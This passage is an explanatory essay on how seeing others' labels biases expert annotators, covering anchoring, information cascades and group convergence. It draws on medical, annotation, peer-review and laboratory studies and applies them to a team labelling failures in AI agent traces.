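Suppose Ben is right on 70% of the runs he labels blind, 90% of the runs where he sees a correct label, and 40% of the runs where he sees a wrong one. If the labels he sees come from Ada, who is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), Ben would also be right 80% of the time. That is better than working blind, but he could have done as well by copying Ada's labels without opening a trace. An expert who weighed both opinions correctly would do at least as well as the better of the two, and usually better. If the source were right only 60% of the time, Ben's accuracy would be 70%, the same as blind, and with a less accurate source he would do worse than blind.

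When an experiment shows as many wrong labels as right ones, the source of the labels is right only half the time. Participants who believe the labels come from a competent colleague may still be acting sensibly when they follow them. Researchers should therefore tell participants how accurate the source is, or show right and wrong labels in their natural proportions. Many published experiments do neither, so they provide clearer evidence that visible labels influence people than of how much of that influence is excessive.

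### A trial with 149 dermatopathologists

A second opinion in medicine closely resembles Ben's situation. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 149 dermatopathologists, physicians who diagnose skin disease from tissue under a microscope. They sorted 90 biopsies of moles and similar growths into five classes, from benign (class I) to the more advanced invasive melanomas (class V).

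Each reader diagnosed a set of 18 biopsies blind, then diagnosed the same set again at least 12 months later. According to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, the researchers did not reveal that the slides were the same. In the second round, the reader saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random subset of the biopsies. These diagnoses were real, but the researchers chose only ones that were more severe or less severe than the reader's own first diagnosis. For the other biopsies, they told the reader that no earlier diagnosis was available. The two rounds produced 5,322 readings.

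The biopsies shown without an earlier diagnosis are needed as a baseline because experts also change their minds unprompted. Compared with when they saw no earlier diagnosis, readers were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe class after seeing a more severe diagnosis, and 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe class after seeing a less severe one.

These ratios are not copying rates. If a share p of readings would move up with no label in view, a copying rate of c raises that share to c + (1 − c)p. Setting this equal to 1.52p gives

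c = 0.52p / (1 − p).

The copying rate is 0.13 if p is 0.2 and 0.35 if p is 0.4. Copying can therefore be common even when the ratio is modest, if experts are inconsistent to begin with.

The researchers also had a specialist panel's reference diagnosis for each biopsy. The Hospitalist (2022), a medical news publication, reports the paper's results separately for readers whose first diagnosis matched the reference and readers whose first diagnosis did not. The table shows the relative risks with 95% confidence intervals.

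| Reader's first diagnosis | Moving up after seeing a more severe diagnosis | Moving down after seeing a less severe diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.52 (1.34–1.73) | 1.38 (1.19–1.59) |
| Correct | 1.96 (1.31–2.93) | 1.37 (1.14–1.64) |
| Incorrect | 1.46 (1.27–1.68) | 1.32 (1.07–1.64) |

Every move in the "correct" row replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, so readers who were right the first time could still be swayed. The intervals overlap, so the 1.96 is not enough to show that correct readers were easier to sway than incorrect ones. Correct readers may also have moved up less often on their own, which would make the same absolute increase a larger ratio.

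Before the trial, 31% of the readers had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them. Their relative risk of moving up was 1.29, compared with 1.64 for those who admitted some influence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups were nearly identical for moving down. A team therefore can't rely on Ben's own account to determine whether Ada's label influenced him.

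It is harder to say how much of this was anchoring in the strict sense. The visible diagnosis always contradicted the reader's own, so a reader who had been right always saw a wrong one. The readers did not know the diagnoses had been chosen this way and had every reason to treat them as an ordinary colleague's opinion. When two equally good physicians disagree about a hard biopsy, each is about equally likely to be right, so it is not irrational for an unsure reader to defer sometimes.

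### Equal accuracy, more agreement

A companion study, *Histopathological Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022), used other physicians' diagnoses without selecting those that contradicted the reader. It combined three readings for each of 100 biopsies, taking the majority class, or the middle one if all three differed. It compared sets of three blind readings with sets in which the later readers saw the earlier diagnoses.

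| | Blind readings | Later readers saw earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Combined diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three in the same class | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three in the same class, when the combined diagnosis was wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |

A single reader was right 65.3% of the time, so a panel was slightly more accurate under either procedure. Exposure to other readers' labels did not make the combined diagnosis less accurate, which is the main evidence against assuming that visible labels do severe harm.

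The copying model partly explains it. With a copying rate of c, the accuracy of Ben's labels is c × (Ada's accuracy) + (1 − c) × (Ben's blind accuracy). If Ben's blind accuracy equals Ada's, copying doesn't change the accuracy of his labels. The majority of three should still be less accurate, because the panel contains fewer separate opinions. Perhaps the readers learned enough from their colleagues to make up for that, or perhaps blind readers shared so many errors that their independence added little accuracy. The confidence interval for the blind panels, 66.3% to 72.1%, is also wide enough to allow a difference of a few points.

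Exposure did, however, make unanimous panels less reliable. The figures in the table imply that roughly 12% of unanimous blind panels were wrong, compared with 15% of unanimous exposed panels. Exposed panels were also unanimous more often, so the share of all panels that were unanimous and wrong rose from about 6% to 9%. A hospital that reviews only the cases on which its readers disagree would miss all of these errors.

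Kerr and colleagues also found that third readers were 0.56 points more confident, on a six-point scale, when they agreed with both earlier diagnoses. They warn that agreement may create unwarranted confidence. But part of the difference must come from easy biopsies, because readers are more likely both to agree on them and to feel sure.

### Correcting a machine's labels

In annotation projects, the first label often comes from a program. Berzak, Huang and colleagues studied this in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), using parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Their five annotators were students with two months of training and five months of practice.

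For each of 360 sentences, one annotator labelled the grammar from scratch and a second corrected those labels. A third corrected the output of one parser, and a fourth corrected the output of another. The correctors did not know where the labels came from. They also had to respond explicitly to every word, so they could not approve a label by overlooking it.

The result was three supposedly correct annotations of the same sentences. Both parsers got about 82% of grammatical links right when scored against the annotation people had made from scratch. When each was scored against the annotation made by correcting its own output, the first parser got 89% and the second 88%. Each parser also scored two to three points higher against the annotation made from the other's output than against the one made from scratch, because the correctors had left in place errors that both parsers made or choices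 that both preferred.

The fifth annotator compared the versions without knowing their origin and more often preferred the one made from scratch. The preference was strong, at 74% to 85% of cases, where a corrector had accepted one parser's label and the other parser disagreed. Where both parsers agreed, the split was close to even. Most of the loss in quality therefore came from labels that only one parser had suggested. Berzak and colleagues propose having people correct only the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch.

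A second annotator had also checked the human version and could have anchored on a colleague's labels. The experiment therefore compares a better anchor with two worse ones and has no condition without an anchor.

People also accept language models' suggestions on far vaguer questions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 online workers to mark themes in quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five workers labelled each quote, all taken from discussions of health and vaccination in New York. When workers saw no suggestions, their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented the labels.

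The suggestions changed the findings. Unassisted workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while workers who saw the model's labels applied it to 19. GPT-4 also looked much better when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against the assisted labels, with an average F1 of 0.79 instead of 0.47. The workers were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

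Nobody knows the correct labels for these quotes, so some of the movement may have been improvement. The jump in F1 is misleading either way, because the model had influenced the labels it was tested against.

### The students who corrected bad suggestions

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a German experiment with more favourable results. The researchers asked 21 students to label tweets as supportive of the government's pandemic measures, opposed to them, neutral or unrelated. One group of seven worked without suggestions, one saw suggestions from a fixed model, and one saw suggestions from a model that the researchers updated with each student's own labels.

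The students accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and that share did not rise as they got used to the model. They made many corrections, such as changing 99 suggestions of "neutral" to "unrelated" in the fixed-model group. On 60 tweets that experts had already labelled, the group without suggestions was right 71% of the time and the fixed-model group 91%. Agreement rose from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.78.

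That improvement is weak evidence of how well the students resisted errors. The model's suggestions for these 60 tweets were right 97% of the time, so their influence was almost always toward the correct answer. The students would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. On new tweets, the model's accuracy was closer to 68%, which is near the share of suggestions the students accepted. But those tweets have no expert labels, so no one can check whether the students rejected the right suggestions.

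The errors they caught were often obvious. For example, the model had labelled a tweet about the protective suit Naomi Campbell wore on a trip as a comment on government policy, apparently because it contained the word "measures". People seem to reject clearly wrong suggestions but accept debatable ones. "Planner, step 1" is debatable, and Ben could easily defend it.

Beck and colleagues also cite three earlier annotation studies that found no measurable bias among expert annotators. Those findings fit poorly with the results of Berzak and colleagues, whose annotators were well trained, and with the dermatopathology trial. Expertise may reduce anchoring on some tasks, but a team shouldn't assume it eliminates the effect.

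### Reviewers who revise their scores

In the experiments so far, people saw a label before committing to their own answer for that round. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues studied what happens when people see others' scores after committing. They recruited 277 faculty members at US medical schools to review 47 research proposals in a real funding competition. Reviewers recorded an overall score from 1 to 8, then saw a range of invented scores attributed to other reviewers, all higher or all lower than their own. The researchers based the awards only on the reviewers' original scores.

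Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of reviews. Nearly all the changes were toward the other scores, and 87% were by a single point. No reviewer changed their score in a control group of 30 reviews, where they saw only their own score again and could revise it.

Since the scores were invented, every revision was a response to noise. Judged by what the reviewers believed, though, they moved too little. The best way to combine two uncertain scores x and y is a weighted average,

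z = a × x + b × y,

with more weight on the more reliable one. Unless a reviewer is far better than everyone else, b is well above zero and the score should nearly always move at least slightly. Some small warranted moves may have disappeared because the scale allowed only whole numbers, but Teplitskiy and colleagues interpret the 47% as a sign that experts overvalue their own opinion, as novices do.

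So experts can give a colleague too little weight as well as too much. Reviewers also revised unevenly. They lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. Women revised more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers revised less often than others. If a panel of experts behaves this way, its revised labels will lean toward those of the experts most reluctant to change, who may not be the most accurate.

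*Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau's review of experiments on peer review, concludes that the experiments show changes in reviewers' behaviour more clearly than any improvement in their judgment.

### What strengthens or weakens the pull

Experts have most reason to follow a colleague when a case is hard. Kathleen Kerr, the senior researcher on the dermatopathology trial, speculates in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects were large because the biopsies were difficult. That is plausible, and it would mean that experts copy most often in the cases where a second opinion is most valuable.

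Researchers have tested whether it matters who gave the label less than one might expect. Teplitskiy and colleagues described the other reviewers as either specialists in the reviewer's own area or data scientists, and reviewers revised about 47% of the time in both cases. Schroeder and colleagues told some workers that the suggestions came from an AI system, and those workers still followed them closely. Neither experiment compared a senior colleague with a junior one, which would matter to a team with a lead engineer.

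**Stated confidence.** An experiment with radiologists, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, suggests that an AI system's recommendation is especially influential when it seems confident. Giving such a recommendation more weight is reasonable if the confidence is justified. But Dawid–Skene and its rivals are often overconfident, as the comparison of aggregation methods showed, so showing an expert these methods' probabilities could be worse than showing only a label.

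When a label comes with reasons, the next expert can check them, but the reasons also direct that expert's attention. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), physicians may rely too much on an AI system when it points to a specific area of an X-ray. But Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, objected in The Hospitalist to hiding first reports altogether, because they sometimes contain critical information. A team can meet part of that objection by showing the next expert the facts but not the conclusions. For example, Ben could see Ada's note that the museum's own website gives a price of 15 euros, but not which component she blamed.

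In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists read images with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the system's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether the advice was right or wrong. Recording an answer first therefore helps experts keep their wrong judgments as well as their right ones. It also doesn't remove the influence of other people's answers, since the peer reviewers had all recorded scores first and still revised nearly half of them. Its clearest advantage is that the team keeps the blind label and can see exactly what changed.

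### From biopsies and tweets to traces

None of these experiments involved AI traces, so we don't know how large the effect would be there. It probably runs in the same direction. Failure attribution, like the biopsy task, is hard enough that qualified people often disagree, so Ben would be unsure in many cases.

Long traces may make anchoring stronger. A pathologist can look over the whole slide whichever diagnosis is attached to it, but an expert who receives a 33-step trace marked "step 20" will probably start at step 20. A long run often contains several errors, so the marked step, or one near it, may well contain a real error. Finding one feels like confirmation, even if a different error was decisive, and the expert may never read the rest as carefully. Annotators who check existing labels instead of starting from scratch may save time partly by searching less.

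Traces also protect against anchoring in a way that a biopsy doesn't. If Ada bases her label on a claim that the blog page had no date, Ben can open step 2 and see the date. Visible labels should therefore do the least harm on questions that the trace can answer, and the most when experts must choose between several real errors, where Ada's answer and Ben's would both look reasonable.

An automatic judge can look more accurate than it is when it is tested on labels it suggested. Suppose the museum team has a language model propose the cause of each failure, asks Ada, Ben and Cora to correct the proposals, and then tests the same model against the corrected labels. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, this kind of testing cut the parsers' measured errors by about a third, although the parsers had not improved. The team could avoid this by testing the judge only on runs that the experts labelled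 before they saw its answer.

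## Cascades: labels added one after another

In a shared spreadsheet, Ben sees one label before giving his own, Cora sees two, and a fourth expert, Dan, sees three. Two papers published in 1992 independently showed that people in such a queue can copy one another into a mistake even if all of them reason perfectly. Banerjee called this herd behaviour in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called it an information cascade, now the usual term, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and stop revealing their own evidence.

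Unlike anchoring, a cascade can form even when every expert reasons correctly. Each expert who follows the earlier labels is more likely to be right, but the group is worse off because it never learns what that expert saw in the trace.

### Why the third expert's evidence drops out

Suppose the planner and the search agent are equally likely to have caused a failure, and each expert's own reading of the trace points to the right one 80% of the time. The readings are independent given the true cause. The experts label one at a time, see the earlier labels but not the reasons for them, and know how accurate everyone is.

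Ada has only her own reading, so she writes down what it suggests, say "planner". Her label multiplies the odds in favour of the planner by 4.

If Ben's reading agrees with Ada's label, he writes "planner". If it points to the search agent, it exactly cancels her label, so the odds are even, and Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that he tosses a coin.

Cora now sees two "planner" labels. Ben's is worth less than Ada's because it may have come from the coin. If the planner is at fault, Ben writes "planner" after Ada with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the search agent is at fault, he still does so with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. His label therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the two labels together give

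planner : search agent = 4 × 1.5 : 1 = 6 : 1.

If Cora's own reading points to the search agent, it divides the 6 to 1 odds by 4 and leaves 1.5 to 1, so the planner is still 60% probable and Cora should write "planner". She would also have written "planner" if her reading had pointed to the planner, so Dan learns nothing from her label. He faces the same odds that she did, and so does everyone after him. Twenty matching labels would contain Ada's reading, part of Ben's, and nothing from the other eighteen experts.

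If Ada and Ben give different labels, Cora can infer that their readings also differed. The two labels cancel out, so Cora is in the same position Ada was in at the start. The copying rate therefore depends on the labels already in the file. It is 0.5 for Ben, 0 for Cora after two conflicting labels, and 1 for Cora after two matching ones.

Cora also has no reason to read the trace once two labels match, since nothing she could find would change her answer. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in their review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that people eventually stop gathering evidence if it takes even a little effort or money.

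### Right 85.7% of the time, however long the queue

The long-run result follows from the first two labels. Ada and Ben are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. With the remaining probability of 0.16 they disagree, and the next two experts start again with the same chances. The queue therefore settles on the right cause with probability

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.12) = 6/7 ≈ 85.7%

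and on the wrong one with probability 1/7, or 14.3%. For experts who are right with probability p, the chance of settling on the right cause is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

After two experts, 84% of queues are already in a cascade, and after four, 97% are. Further experts add almost nothing, so a queue of a hundred is right no more than 85.7% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote of three blind experts. A queue helps even less on harder failures. If each expert is right 60% of the time, the queue settles on the right cause only 63% of the time.

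The comparison with three blind experts depends on the assumption that Ben flips a coin when he is torn. If he always goes with his own reading instead, two matching labels contain two full readings, and the queue settles on the right cause with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94.1%. The table compares both versions with blind labelling for a panel of exactly three experts.

| | Three blind experts | Queue, Ben tosses a coin when torn | Queue, Ben keeps his own reading when torn |
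|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label is right | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| All three agree | 52% | 84% | 68% |
| Label is right when all three agree | 98.5% | 85.7% | 94.1% |

In the last column, the majority is as accurate as with blind experts, because Cora's vote matters only when the first two disagree, and then she uses her own reading under either procedure. But the panel agrees more often, and its agreement is weaker evidence that the label is correct, as Kerr and colleagues found with their pathology panels.

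The middle column also shows why people would choose to see earlier labels even when it hurts the panel. Cora is right 84.8% of the time in that queue and 80% when she works blind.

### Urns and coloured balls

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, built a version of this queue with balls and urns. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money for a correct answer. A single draw pointed to the correct urn two thirds of the time. When the first announcements agreed, later participants usually followed them, even when their own draw pointed to the other urn, and some of these cascades led to the wrong answer.

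Collecting enough of the rare situations takes dozens of people and many rounds, so *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled the data from 13 such experiments. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, whereas someone who weighed everything correctly would do so as soon as the odds passed 1 to 1. When following others was the better bet, participants failed to follow them more often than not.

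Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that Weizsäcker's method overstates people's bias toward their own evidence. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of each draw from the observed draws, although participants knew the true reliability from the rules. Under that method, even simulated players who judged the odds correctly but sometimes made mistakes looked biased. The reanalysis used the true values and a largely overlapping dataset of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Participants followed others in 60% of the situations where they should have, compared with 44% in the original analysis, and followed their own evidence in 92% of the situations where that was better. Half of them abandoned their own evidence once the chance that it was wrong reached 61%, compared with 68% in the original analysis.

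The correction seems sound to me as a matter of arithmetic, but it leaves the direction of the bias alone.

 People still give their own evidence somewhat too much weight.

In Cora's position, with two matching labels against her own reading, the planner is 60% probable, which is almost exactly the point where the average participant is as likely to follow the earlier labels as not. Real cascades should therefore let some private information through, because some experts in Cora's place will follow their own reading and write "search agent". This lowers their own accuracy but gives the experts after them better evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues' review makes the same point about overconfident people, who reveal information that a more modest person would have withheld.

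### Groups that answer in turn

In an urn experiment, participants have no details to study and cannot be partly right. Frey and van de Rijt, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, used questions that people could think about, such as which of two shapes has the larger area or which of two paintings is a van Gogh. According to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-option questions. In one condition they could see how many earlier participants had chosen each option, and in the other they could not.

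On the 25 questions that most people got right when answering blind, the eight sessions produced 200 majority answers per condition. The majority was right in 179 of them when participants answered blind and in 160 when they could see earlier answers. Blind answering did better in seven sessions and tied in the other. Yet Frey and van de Rijt also found that seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate. Cora's figures in the queue have the same pattern, with individual accuracy rising and majority accuracy falling.

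A second experiment, held online, included groups of 100. On easy questions, the effect of early mistakes faded over a long enough sequence, but on difficult ones, a wrong majority sustained itself and showed no tendency to correct itself.

The online groups also departed from the theory. In a perfect cascade, the hundredth vote counts for no more than the third, but in these groups earlier votes had more influence on people who voted later. If the share of earlier votes for the right answer was ten percentage points higher, the odds of a right vote were about 1.27 times as high among the first 50 people and 1.45 times as high among the second 50. Some increase is reasonable, since a share based on more votes is less subject to luck. But many of those votes were themselves responses to earlier ones, so the increase should worry anyone who keeps a long list of visible labels.

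Visible answers may help when most people would be wrong on their own. In a large group answering blind, the majority is then almost certain to be wrong, but if answers are visible, a few early correct ones can tip the group toward the right answer. On such questions, groups of 100 had a correct majority 30% of the time with visible answers and 9% without. The laboratory groups also did better with visible answers (57.5% against 35%), though that difference could be due to chance. Online groups of 15 showed no benefit. Frey and van de Rijt designed the experiments around easier questions, so they included few that most people would get wrong. These questions still matter for failure attribution because blind labels do not protect a team from a misconception that most of its experts share.

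### Songs and comments

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to know what people would have chosen alone. Patients have turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients on the waiting list had refused them, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues' review, but researchers cannot repeat the process with those refusals hidden. Two large online experiments solved this problem by randomising what people saw.

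In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so the experiment repeated the same process eight times.

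The hits differed from world to world. The songs rated best by visitors who saw no download counts rarely did badly and those rated worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could reach almost any level of popularity. When the researchers made popularity more prominent by ranking the songs, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

This is good evidence that early choices can determine later ones. It is weaker evidence of cascades in the strict sense, because a high rank also makes a song easier to find, and people may enjoy hearing what others hear. Choosing a song also has no correct answer. The closest parallel in failure attribution is a run with several defensible causes, where the recorded cause may depend on which expert labeled the run first.

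In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some of about 100,000 new comments one positive vote, gave others one negative vote, and left the rest alone. A random vote contains no information about the comment, so any effect on later votes is distortion.

The positive vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and the effect accumulated until final ratings were 25% higher on average. The negative vote drew more negative votes, but it also drew users who voted the comment up to counter the negative vote, and final ratings were about the same as they would have been without it.

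Annotation teams don't vote labels up or down, but a reviewer who approves or rejects an existing label does something similar. If the asymmetry carries over, later reviewers will recheck a mistaken rejection but add their own approvals to a mistaken approval. This is a guess, because users of a news site may correct unfair criticism for social reasons that don't apply to a label on a trace.

### What makes a cascade likely

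Cascades form because a label conveys little of what its author knows. A "planner" label looks the same whether Ben is certain or guessing. A form with two or three categories and no space for reasons loses the most information, especially if it displays labels in the order they arrived.

A longer list of categories does not necessarily prevent cascades. In Banerjee's model, people choose from infinitely many options and still herd, because only the exactly right option earns a reward. Someone else's choice might be right, but the option next to it is almost certainly wrong, so there is no benefit in shifting slightly from that choice toward one's own evidence. Decisive-step labels are similar. Even in a run of 33 steps, if Ada has marked step 20, an unsure colleague gains nothing by marking 19.

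The order of the experts also matters, and the natural order, with the best expert first, can make the group less accurate. Suppose Ada labels first and is right 81% of the time, while everyone else is right 80% of the time. Ben and everyone after him should then follow her even when their own readings disagree, so the group is right 81% of the time, compared with 85.7% if Ada were also right 80% of the time. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, had its judges vote in reverse order of seniority, and Bikhchandani and colleagues' review notes that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do.

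Pay can produce the same conformity even when annotators cannot see each other's labels. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) studies annotators who want their employer to think they are well informed. If the employer judges them by how often they agree with one another, they may all report a shared prejudice, even those who know better. In one example, teaching assistants give higher marks to neat handwriting because they expect the others to. The employer cannot detect this from the labels alone, but a small number of cases with known answers is enough to remove the incentive.

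### What breaks one

A cascade is fragile because it rests on little evidence. The odds in favor of the planner are still 6 to 1 no matter how many experts have written "planner". If someone adds a note to the file that doubles the odds of the search agent, which is weaker evidence than one expert's reading, the odds for the planner drop to 3 to 1. The next expert whose own reading points to the search agent should then write "search agent". Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that cascades in their two-option queue are generally fragile in this way.

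If all the experts record what they saw, later readers can combine that evidence, and a long enough queue of experts will almost certainly reach the right answer. This assumes that the experts look at different things or make independent mistakes. For example, five notes that all cite the date on the blog page should count as one piece of evidence.

A better-informed expert who labels late can also break a cascade. Against odds of 6 to 1, that expert must be right more than 85.7% of the time. One who is right 90% of the time should write "search agent" when the trace points there, and colleagues who know that expert's record will learn something from the label. Even an ordinary expert sometimes finds decisive evidence in a trace, such as a tool call that never ran. If someone keeps reading the trace and evidence that strong turns up from time to time, a wrong consensus is eventually overturned,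 though in theory this can take a very long time.

Stated confidence works if the scale is fine enough. If Ada writes "80% planner", Ben can combine that with his own reading and report 50% or 94%, and Cora can tell which reading he had. A coarse scale can be worse than none. The 2021 review gives an example in which experts are right 70% of the time and the penalty is the squared distance between their answer and the truth. If the only answers are 0 and 1, the first expert follows the evidence, with an expected penalty of 0.30. If the form also allows ½, the penalty for that answer is only 0.25, so the first expert picks it whatever the trace suggests. Later experts learn nothing from that answer, so they do the same. Adding an "unsure" box to the form could therefore do harm if many experts would tick it. With five evenly spaced answers instead of three, the typical error of the final answer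 falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

The most dependable remedy is to add blind labels. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated queues of 1,000 people who were each right 75% of the time, and occasionally made public an extra piece of evidence as good as one person's own. A blind label shown to the queue would have the same effect. Without these releases, 81% of the queues had settled on the right answer by the end. An average of one release per 1,000 people raised this to 86%, and ten raised it to 98%. Teams won't have 1,000 experts label one trace, but it is encouraging that so few releases per person helped this much.

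### What a chain of three can show

Suppose the museum team finds "planner, planner, planner" in its spreadsheet. Only Cora could have been in a cascade, because Ben saw only one earlier label. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time would still agree on 52% of failures without seeing each other's labels, so one unanimous row is weak evidence of a cascade.

Counting how often all three experts agree over many failures would show that they influence each other, but not how. In the queue where Ben tosses a coin, all three agree on 84% of failures. They would also agree on 84% if Ben and Cora copied Ada 73% of the time without reasoning about the evidence.

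The rows where Ada and Ben disagree are more useful. Under the cascade model their labels cancel, so Cora uses her own reading and sides with Ada half the time. If she is copying Ada, she sides with Ada about 86% of the time. Ada and Ben disagree on only 16% of failures under the cascade model and about 9% under copying, so the team would need at least a hundred failures, preferably several hundred, to tell the two models apart.

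Even then, the team would not know what Cora thought before she saw the labels. People can all give the same answer without being in a cascade, because stronger evidence of their own might still have changed their minds. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) reports an experiment that separated cascades from this kind of agreement by having participants state their beliefs as well as their choices. The museum team could do something similar by having Cora record a blind label first. If she then switches whenever two colleagues agree against her, but not when only one disagrees, that is the first step of a cascade.

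Three annotators can show only that first step. A cascade is worse than anchoring because the fourth, fifth and sixth labels add no information, and a panel of three has no fourth label. With a panel this small, the team should call what it finds anchoring or copying, and use "cascade" only for longer sequences in which it also knows what the later experts thought on their own.

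## When a group sees its own average

In a cascade, each expert answers once, in turn. A team can instead collect a blind answer from everyone, show everyone all the answers, and let them answer again. Most experiments on this procedure use numerical answers, which failure analysis also involves. TRAIL's annotators rate the impact of each error. An expert may also state a confidence, such as 80% that the planner caused the failure, or divide responsibility among the components.

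Some of these numbers have a true value. Reruns can show how often a correction rescues a run, and a company can count the hours it lost to a failure. But the planner's share of the blame has no true value to check against, so a team can see its experts converge on a number and still not know whether it is correct. The experiments below all use questions with known answers.

### Why an average can beat its members

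For n answers xᵢ with mean x̄ and a true value T,

(x̄ − T)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of the mean equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the answers. This follows from writing each error xᵢ − T as (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − T), where T is the true value and x̄ is the mean, then squaring and averaging. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Variance is never negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the average individual squared error, even if the experts are biased or have copied each other.

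Suppose Ada, Ben, Cora and Dan estimate what percentage of reruns would succeed if the developers corrected the planner's step. They answer 20, 40, 60 and 80. They then see their mean of 50, and each moves their answer halfway towards it. They do this once more. Reruns later show that the true figure is 60.

| | Answers | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
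| Blind | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| Second round | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 225 | 125 | 100 |
| Third round | 42.5, 47.5, 52.5, 57.5 | 131.25 | 31.25 | 100 |

The mean stays at 50, so the team's estimate does not improve. The experts get closer to the truth on average, although Cora started with the right answer and moved away from it. By the third round, the true value of 60 is outside the range of answers, so a manager who reads that range as the uncertainty would rule it out.

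### Five rounds in Zurich

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran this procedure with 144 students in groups of 12. The students answered each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006, five times. For two questions they saw none of the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average from the previous round, and for two they saw everyone's answers from all previous rounds. The researchers paid for every answer within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, so nobody earned anything by agreeing with the group.

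Lorenz and colleagues name three effects. The first, the social influence effect, is that the answers converged but the group's error did not fall significantly. The second, the range reduction effect, is that the truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. The researchers scored each set of 12 answers from 6, if the truth lay between the two middle answers, down to 0, if it lay outside all of them. Feedback lowered the score by about one point, and showing the average lowered it more than showing the full list.

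The third is the confidence effect, in which feedback raised students' certainty relative to the control condition. They rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers. A team that collects confidence ratings after such a round should not treat them as independent evidence, because all the experts may have become more confident for the same reason.

### How they measured accuracy

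In this experiment, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than individuals' first answers in only 21.3% of cases, even before anyone saw it. Most students guessed too low, and a few guessed far too high. For example, Switzerland recorded 9,272 assaults in 2006, but the mean of the first guesses was 135,051 and the median was 4,000.

This does not contradict the identity, which is about average squared error, not the typical person's error. If three experts say that a failure wasted 10 hours, a fourth says 210, and the true figure is 12, the mean of 60 is further from the truth than three of the four answers. Its squared error is still smaller than the average of the four experts' squared errors, because the fourth expert's error is so large.

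Because the guesses were so lopsided, Lorenz and colleagues sensibly took logarithms and scored each group by its geometric mean, which beat individuals' first answers in 77.1% of cases. This choice complicates the main result. The students who saw an average saw the arithmetic mean, which was too high on all six questions, while the geometric mean was too low on all six. Students who moved towards the average they saw therefore pulled the group's score towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the group's error fell slightly, especially in the condition with averages, and that their significance tests partly support this. The experiment is better evidence that feedback creates false precision than that it makes the group's estimate worse.

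Researchers also disputed whose accuracy matters. In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011), Farrell pointed out that the students' own answers had improved. Rauhut accepted this in *Reply to Farrell* (2011) and explained it with the identity. If the mean's error stays the same and the variance falls, the average individual error must fall too. Rauhut's concern was an outside decision-maker who sees a spread of confident opinions and assumes that the truth lies in the middle.

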